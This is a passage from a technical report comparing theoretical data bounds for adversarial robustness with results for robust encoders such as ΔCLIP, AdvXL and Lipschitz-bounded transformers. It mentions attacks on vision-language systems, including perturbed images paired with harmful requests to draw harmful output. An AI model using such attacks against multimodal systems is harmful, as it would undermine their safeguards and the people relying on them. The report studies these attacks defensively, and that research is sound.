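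*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Robustness improved roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. The attacks did not use the models' internal workings, so these results are weak evidence of robustness to the worst-case perturbations that AutoAttack searches for.

### Comparison with the theorems

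Schmidt and colleagues' factor of √d is about 55 for CIFAR-10. If robust accuracy needed 55 times as many examples as ordinary accuracy, about 2.8 million images would give robust accuracy close to the 94% that ordinary networks reach with 50,000. The scaling law predicts only 65% for 2.8 million perfect images, even with an unlimited network, though repeated passes through the images would probably help. The theorem gives a minimum for one artificial distribution, so CIFAR-10 could need more data without contradicting it.

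The experiments do not test how the requirement grows with d, because every CIFAR-10 image has the same number of coordinates. ImageNet photographs have 49 times as many, but comparing the two datasets would not isolate the effect of d, because their classes, attack radius and amount of training data also differ.

The power law in g is consistent with the exponential bounds for Lipschitz functions, because those bounds also give a power law when the dimension d is fixed. Stone's rate, for example, has an exponent of 2/(d + 2). The table compares how much more data it takes to halve the error that data can remove.

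| Source of the rate | Exponent | Factor for halving the error |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted law on CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 20 |
| Stone's rate, d = 13 | 0.13 | 181 |
| Stone's rate, d = 26 | 0.07 | 16,384 |
| Stone's rate, d = 3,072 | 0.0007 | about 10⁴⁶³ |

An exponent of 0.23 would correspond to about 7 dimensions, fewer than any of Pope and colleagues' estimates for CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough because the fitted law uses a different loss and its exponent partly reflects longer training. Still, the measured improvement is much faster than the worst-case rate at the pixel dimension.

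A curve fitted to one dataset, such as CIFAR-10, can show that the worst case is a poor prediction for that dataset over the range of sizes researchers have tried. It cannot refute the worst-case theorems, because the dataset need not be one of their hard distributions.

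## Are the bounds a barrier for very large multimodal models?

A multimodal model takes more than one kind of input, usually images and text. In a common design, an image encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers, which a language model processes along with the words of a question. The best-known encoder is CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers.

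The ΔCLIP encoder, described in *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), is documented well enough to compare with the theorems. It is a standard-size transformer with 32 blocks of about 12 × 1,280² weights each, so p is about 6.3 × 10⁸. It was trained on DataComp-1B, so n is about 1.3 × 10⁹. Its largest training images are 336 by 336 pixels with three color channels, so d is 338,688.

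### Fitting below the noise level

The universal law and Theorem 3.9 limit L only for a model whose training error is below the noise level. Von Berg and colleagues state that current language models have enough capacity to reach a training loss near zero, which would satisfy this condition. But a model trained on trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) is unlikely to reach a loss that low.

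A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct one. The noise level is the loss of the true distribution. If a single model is chosen before seeing the text, the probability that it gives the text at least 2ᵏ times its true probability is at most 2⁻ᵏ, by Markov's inequality. A model whose parameters take up B bits has at most 2ᴮ possible settings, so by a union bound, training almost never finds a setting that gives the text much more than 2ᴮ times its true probability. The training loss on n tokens is therefore at most about B/n bits per token below the noise level.

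A model with 10 billion parameters of 16 bits each, trained on 10 trillion tokens, has a B/n of 0.016 bits per token. It can memorise some passages, especially ones that recur, but it cannot fit much of the noise in its data. The theorem of von Berg and colleagues does not cover this model, because the theorem requires the logarithm of the number of classifiers to be at least n, and here that logarithm is about n/90.

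ΔCLIP is a less clear case. Its training processed 5.76 billion images, or about 4.4 passes through the dataset, and 16-bit parameters would hold about 8 bits for each image. This leaves room for substantial memorisation. However, memorisation is harder because each pass used freshly perturbed images and half of the captions were machine-written replacements for web captions. The noise level of web captions is also unknown, so we cannot tell whether the condition holds.

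The packing bound has no such condition.

### Isoperimetry in photographs and text

Isoperimetry requires every function with a small Lipschitz constant to be nearly constant on the data. Average brightness is a simple test of this for photographs. Adding up all the colour values and dividing by √d gives a function with L = 1. If the values varied independently, each by about 0.25, the function would also vary by about 0.25. But some photographs are brighter overall than others. If average brightness varies by 0.1 between photographs, the function varies by 0.1 × √d, or about 58.

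The law allows mixtures, so we could sort the photographs into groups of similar brightness and apply the law within each group. We would also have to group them by other large-scale patterns, such as whether the light comes from the left or the right. The number of groups has to stay small compared with nε², which is about 5 million for ΔCLIP's data if ε is 0.06. We don't know whether photographs can be divided this way.

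Text has similar patterns. The share of French words in a document changes very little when one word changes, yet it is close to 0 for most documents and close to 1 for some. If words were independent, this share would be almost the same for every document. Grouping documents by language removes this variation, but topic, style and author also affect many words at once.

### Dimension for tokens and embeddings

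An encoder turns an image into lists of numbers called embeddings. ΔCLIP divides a 336×336-pixel image into 576 patches and represents each patch by 1,280 numbers, which gives 737,280 coordinates, about twice as many as the image has. The extra coordinates do not raise the intrinsic dimension, because a smooth function of an image cannot vary in more directions than the image does. The attacker also controls the pixels rather than the embedding, so d in the bounds is the dimension of the images.

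Text is discrete, so it has no arbitrarily small perturbations. One way to define distance is to count the tokens that differ between two texts of equal length. The closest distinct texts are then 1 apart, so any score between −1 and 1 has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. Requiring a much smaller constant would be a mistake for many tasks, since replacing "now" with "not" can reverse the correct answer.

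Text length replaces dimension in the packing argument. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. If a coin toss decided each text's label, no realistic dataset would help predict the labels of new texts. Language models can learn from about 10¹³ tokens because the next token depends on patterns that many texts share.

### The choice of norm

Most tests of image encoders limit the change to each colour value, typically to 4/255. The Euclidean length of a change is at most √d times the largest change to any coordinate, a standard conversion that *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses. For ΔCLIP's images √d is 582, so a Euclidean certificate needs a radius of 9.1 to cover every change allowed at 4/255. As described earlier, the best certified networks for ImageNet handle fewer than a quarter of test images at a radius of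 1.

A Euclidean radius of 9.1 also covers changes that the original limit does not. Turning ten pixels from black to white is a change of length √30, or about 5.5, and can alter a small digit on a photographed receipt. A model that reads both versions correctly cannot also give a constant answer within 9.1 of each, however much data it has. The limit of 4/255 per value excludes this change, so it does not create this conflict between accuracy and robustness. For documents, whether robustness is feasible therefore depends first on the norm and then on the sample size.

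### The bounds for ΔCLIP

The table applies the bounds to ΔCLIP. The first two dimensions are the ends of Pope and colleagues' range for ImageNet. The last column gives the packing threshold ½(D/2s)ᵈ, using a diameter of 1 and the separation of 0.18 that Yang and colleagues measured on Restricted ImageNet.

| Dimension | nd | Lower limit on L, √(nd/p) | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | 7.3 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
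| 43 | 5.6 × 10¹⁰ | 9.4 | 6.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| 338,688 | 4.4 × 10¹⁴ | 840 | about 10¹⁵⁰²⁷⁵ |

According to the second column, keeping L near 1 would take 54 to 89 times as many parameters as ΔCLIP has if the intrinsic dimension is the right one to use, and about 700,000 times as many if the pixel dimension is. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, and assume that the model fits its noisy data almost exactly and that images lie at a distance of about 1 from their centre.

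Using actual pixel units changes the result. As in the comparison with certified networks, a model with outputs of ±1 and a certified radius ρ has L = 1/ρ. If v is the largest amount by which any function with L = 1 typically varies on the data, the law becomes

p ≥ n(ρ/v)².

If pixel values are independent, v is 0.25 and, for ρ = 9.1, the law requires 1.7 trillion parameters. If photographs also differ in average brightness by 0.1, v is at least 58 and the requirement falls to at most 32 million. ΔCLIP's 630 million parameters fall between these figures. Dividing the photographs into more uniform groups would reduce v and raise the requirement. Without a much better description of how photographs vary, we therefore cannot use the law to judge whether ΔCLIP is too small.

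Wu and colleagues' bound without isoperimetry holds in any norm but, as explained earlier, never rules out a model with L = 1. They still advise using a model with about as many parameters as training examples, or slightly more. ΔCLIP has about half as many parameters as training examples. For ΔCLIP, with 43 dimensions and ε = 0.06, their Theorem 3.9 guarantees only that L is at least about 0.0001.

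Every packing threshold in the table exceeds ΔCLIP's 1.3 billion examples, and the one in the first row is 130 times as large. At this separation, the threshold passes the size of the dataset at 22 dimensions. If the separation were 0.4 of the diameter, that would not happen until 98 dimensions.

Yet ΔCLIP, without any training on ImageNet's labels, recognises 60% of ImageNet test pictures under attack, choosing among a thousand categories. It does this by zero-shot classification, using only the similarity between a picture and the name of each category. As explained earlier, pretraining cannot help with labels decided by coin tosses, so the packing bound's assumption that labels are independent fails here.

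### Why attention has no global constant

In a transformer, self-attention lets each token collect information from the others. The layer multiplies the tokens by learned matrices, then computes a dot product between the current token and every token. The softmax function turns these products into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the tokens.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs. A case with three one-dimensional tokens, 0, −R and R, shows why. With all learned weights equal to 1, the products for the first token are all zero, so its output is the plain average, 0. Moving that token slightly towards R increases the weight on R and reduces the weight on −R. The slope at zero is

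(1 + 2R²)/3,

which is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. With R = 100, moving the token from 0 to 0.05 changes its output from 0 to about 99. In general, the slope at zero contains the variance of the tokens, which has no upper limit.

The Lipschitz constant is finite on a bounded region. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the restriction to bounded inputs matters little in practice, because a real model has only finitely many possible inputs. But a finite constant may still be too large to be useful. The bounds collected in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* grow with both the size of the tokens and their number.

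Most transformers normalise tokens before attention, which limits the tokens' size. A common method, RMSNorm, divides each token by √(m + ε), where m is the average of its squared coordinates and ε here is a small constant. However, the normalisation can be steep near zero, with a slope of up to 1/√ε, which is 1,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶. If ε is zero, the output jumps when a token passes through zero, so the finite Lipschitz constant is lost.

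Depth is a further problem because a transformer block usually adds its output to its input, so a block whose own constant is K can multiply the overall constant by 1 + K. With K = 5 and 32 blocks, the bound is 6³², or about 8 × 10²⁴. *ROAD* (2026), a paper on distilling large models into faster ones, analyses a transformer component whose B blocks each start with their output scaled by 1/B. The factor per block is then 1 + K/B, and the total stays below e^K at any depth. In the same example, the bound falls to about 104. This guarantee covers only the start of training, since the scales can change afterwards.

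Kim and colleagues propose replacing the dot products with negative squared distances and using the same matrix on both sides of the comparison. Attention then has a finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. For ΔCLIP's 576 patches, the part of their bound that depends on the number of tokens is about 16 when distance means the largest coordinate change, but about 400 for Euclidean distance. The weights multiply both figures, so the Euclidean bound is still very large after a few layers, although the true constant may be much smaller.

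### Transformers trained with a fixed bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained the language models with bounds of 10 and 10²⁶⁴ mentioned earlier. They replaced the sum of a block's input and output with a weighted average, scaled down the dot products in attention and removed the normalisation layers. They also limited the norm of each weight matrix after every training step. Their bounds measure the size of a change as the largest root-mean-square change to any token, so they are not comparable with Euclidean constants.

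The table shows their results on web text for models with 145 million parameters. LipsFormer is an earlier design that limits the weights only at the start of training. Accuracy is the share of tokens in held-out text that a model predicts correctly.

| Model | Training tokens | Bound on L | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.7 billion | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
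| LipsFormer | 0.7 billion | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 61 |
| Strictest limit on weights | 0.7 billion | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Looser limit | 0.7 billion | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Loosest limit | 2.8 billion | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

The largest bounds appear to be very loose. To calculate a bound, Newhouse and colleagues assume the worst possible activations (the numbers passed between layers) at every layer, and this worst case grows with depth. In a test on 393,000 tokens, the model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ never produced an activation above 160. Its actual sensitivity is unknown, but it could be many orders of magnitude below the bound.

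The result for L = 10 does not show that the model lacked data. An ordinary transformer reached 39.4% with the same number of tokens, so the text contained enough information for that accuracy. A constrained model may still need more text to extract that information. Researchers usually check this by comparing training and test error, but these models saw each token about once, so the two errors are nearly equal by design. Using more data would also add training steps, which makes the effects of data and computation hard to separate.

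The scale of the scores may also explain part of the loss. For one token to have a probability of one-half against 50,000 equally unlikely alternatives, its score must be 10.8 higher than theirs. Newhouse and colleagues chose the scale of the final scores by trial and error and say they found no principled way to set it. The experiments on image classifiers showed that this choice can change accuracy by more than 20 points at a fixed L.

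Smaller problems gave better results. A transformer with about 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare's text with a Lipschitz bound below 2, reached 60% accuracy. Its loss of 1.29 was lower than the 1.47 of a larger published baseline, although that baseline may not have been well tuned. Newhouse and colleagues also trained two simple networks on CIFAR-10 to the same accuracy of about 45%. One had a bound of 15.2 and kept more of its accuracy under attack than the other, which had a bound of 7,618.8. Both networks used the same data, so the 500-fold difference in bounds came from the training method.

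That method relies on Muon, an optimiser that limits the spectral norm of every update. Combined with weight decay, which shrinks the weights by a fixed proportion at each step, Muon keeps the spectral norm of each matrix below about 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the decay. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* uses this property to calculate a Lipschitz bound for adversarially trained networks. The product of the layers' norms can still be large. With λ = 0.1, each matrix can have a norm of 10, so the product over 32 matrices can reach 10³².

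Other researchers have changed the attention layer. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) cites a self-attention layer with Lipschitz constant 1, as well as LipShiFT, a certified vision transformer based on shifts like those in LipNeXt. No result here combines a small proven constant with the accuracy of an ordinary large language model.

### Robust encoders

Robustness under attack has improved much faster than certified robustness. The first robust versions of CLIP came from adversarial fine-tuning, which is brief further training on perturbed images. TeCoA, one such method, trains the encoder to match perturbed ImageNet pictures to the names of their classes. FARE, a 2024 method by Schlarmann and colleagues, needs no labels because it trains the encoder to keep its embedding of a perturbed picture close to the original CLIP's embedding of the clean one.

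Wang, Xie and colleagues instead trained on perturbed images from the start. They trained ΔCLIP on 5.12 billion images of 112 by 112 pixels, then on 512 million at 224 pixels and 128 million at 336 pixels, with stronger attacks at each stage. Training took about a week on a large pod of Google's TPU processors. Including the attack steps, it used roughly 5 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, about four times as many as the largest CIFAR-10 run in the previous section.

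The table gives accuracy on clean images, then accuracy when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 4/255. All the results are zero-shot, except that TeCoA and FARE were trained on ImageNet. ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions, ImageNet-A contains photographs that ordinary classifiers often get wrong, and EuroSAT contains satellite images.

| Test images | CLIP | TeCoA | FARE | ΔCLIP |
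|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% / 0% | 74.9% / 42.5% | 70.8% / 35.4% | 74.8% / 60.0% |
| ObjectNet | 71.7% / 0% | 39.6% / 13.1% | 43.9% / 9.7% | 63.3% / 42.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.5% / 0% | 19.8% / 3.0% | 23.7% / 2.6% | 46.1% / 21.6% |
| Stanford Cars | 79.4% / 0% | 37.8% / 8.5% | 63.8% / 12.7% | 91.7% / 88.0% |
| EuroSAT | 61.4% / 0% | 22.5% / 6.5% | 18.2% / 11.1% | 37.8% / 5.0% |

ΔCLIP is nearly as accurate as CLIP on clean ImageNet pictures, and its robustness carries over to most other datasets. Wang, Xie and colleagues think the fine-tuned models do worse because they overfit ImageNet, which is much less varied than web data. But training on a billion images did not make ΔCLIP robust to every kind of picture. On EuroSAT, it is less robust than either fine-tuned model, and on ImageNet-A, its clean accuracy is about 31 points lower than CLIP's.

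ΔCLIP is also about twice as large as the other three encoders, so the table does not isolate the effect of data. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, by Malik, Naseer and Khan, provides a better comparison by attaching different encoders to the same 7-billion-parameter language model. The resulting system, LLaVA, writes captions and answers questions about images. Captions receive a CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human-written captions. The results under attack use a strong combination of attacks, with changes of up to 8/255.

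| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Small encoder, adversarial training on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL, adversarial training on captioned web images | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

The AdvXL encoder in the last row is the same size as CLIP and FARE, so its advantage over FARE does not come from more parameters. A larger version raised the caption score under attack only from 41.6 to 44.2. Fine-tuning AdvXL on ImageNet classes reduced its robustness. Even the billion-parameter version then scored 34.4 on captions, less than the smaller encoder without this fine-tuning.

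Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial training on images paired with text matters more than scale with images alone. Their evidence about scale with images alone is weak, because the encoder trained only on ImageNet is much smaller than AdvXL and saw about a thousandth as many different images. Adversarially training an encoder on a billion images without captions would test image-only training at scale.

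The training method also matters. When Malik and colleagues applied adversarial training to a LLaVA system with the ordinary CLIP encoder, its caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 on clean images and from 1.1 to zero under attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues report a similar failure. But adversarial training that started from the robust AdvXL encoder raised accuracy on attacked questions from 25.9% to 30.2%.

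*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) suggests that earlier fine-tuning methods gave up clean accuracy unnecessarily. Its R-Adapt methods reached 64% to 67% clean accuracy across several datasets, compared with 49% to 56% for earlier robust versions of CLIP. One version needed no training, yet its average robust accuracy was 48.4%, slightly above TeCoA's 48.2%. At least some of the earlier trade-off between clean and robust accuracy therefore came from how researchers adapted CLIP rather than from a shortage of images.

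### Scale without robust training

Ordinary training at scale did not make these systems robust to attacks that use the model's internal workings. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 0% under attack on all 15 datasets that Wang, Xie and colleagues tested. LLaVA, which adds a language model with 7 billion parameters, still scored close to zero with the ordinary CLIP encoder. Malik and colleagues also tried warning the language model in its prompt that an image might be perturbed, which barely helped with the ordinary encoder but gave some additional protection with robust ones.

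Scale appears to improve robustness more when attacks do not use a model's internal workings, as in the comparison of 36 vision models described earlier. The two results are compatible, because a larger dataset can make errors harder to find without removing them.

Training on pixel perturbations has limits as well. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested vision-language models on naturally occurring difficulties in classification, segmentation and question answering. The robust versions of CLIP did worse than the original in most cases. The theorems this report is about cover small changes to an image's pixels, not natural difficulties such as an object in an unusual setting.

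The evidence above is indirect for text, because all of these attacks change images. When Malik and colleagues paired perturbed images with harmful requests, robust encoders reduced harmful output. But this protects the system against changes to the image, and a bound on an image encoder does not limit how a language model responds to different words.

### Data requirements or design limits

One position is that small global constants are unattainable at this scale because they require too much data. The strongest support is that no large transformer has both a small proven constant and normal accuracy. Training on more varied data also produced the largest gains in robustness, and even ΔCLIP loses 15 points on ImageNet under attack. Some of what a multimodal model must learn is arbitrary, such as which name belongs to which face. It can't infer a person's name from patterns in other faces,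 so it needs at least one example of each person, as in the packing argument.

But the number of such examples grows with the number of people, not exponentially with the number of pixels. The exponential bounds assume that labels can be arbitrary throughout the input space, and the zero-shot results contradict that assumption for ordinary object categories. The law of robustness does not establish a barrier either, because large language models cannot fit much noise and the number of parameters it requires for ΔCLIP ranges from 32 million to 1.7 trillion, depending on how photographs vary.

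The other position is that architecture, computation and the choice of threat are the main limits. The experiments support this more directly. With the same data, a different training method reduced a network's Lipschitz bound 500-fold at equal accuracy, and R-Adapt raised clean accuracy without lowering robustness. Computation is a practical obstacle, since Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that adversarial training often adds 5 to 10 times the computation of ordinary training. For documents, a large Euclidean radius is the wrong requirement at any sample size. But the gains from web-scale adversarial training suggest that data would still matter if the designs improved.

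A model can be robust near real images without having a small Lipschitz constant everywhere. Malik and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of clean and attacked images, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.53 for CLIP and about 0.95 for their robust model. For embeddings of length 1, these values correspond to distances of 0.97 and 0.32, so the attack moved the robust embeddings about a third as far. Their training did not limit the global Lipschitz constant. However, they tested only particular attacks, and a stronger one could move the embeddings further.

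A partial constraint could turn such stability into a guarantee for some tasks. In zero-shot classification, each category has a fixed text embedding tᵢ, and its score is the dot product with the image embedding. If the encoder has constant L, an image perturbation δ changes the difference between two scores by at most

L · ‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖ · ‖δ‖.

Only the image encoder needs a Lipschitz bound, because the attacker does not change the category names. Suppose the leading category is ahead of another by 0.05 and their text embeddings are 0.63 apart. A certificate for a Euclidean radius of 1 then requires the encoder's Lipschitz constant L to be below about 0.08, which is strict. For a system that writes free text, a proof would also have to bound every layer of the language model, at least for embeddings near the original, because the image embedding passes through all those layers before it affects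 a word.
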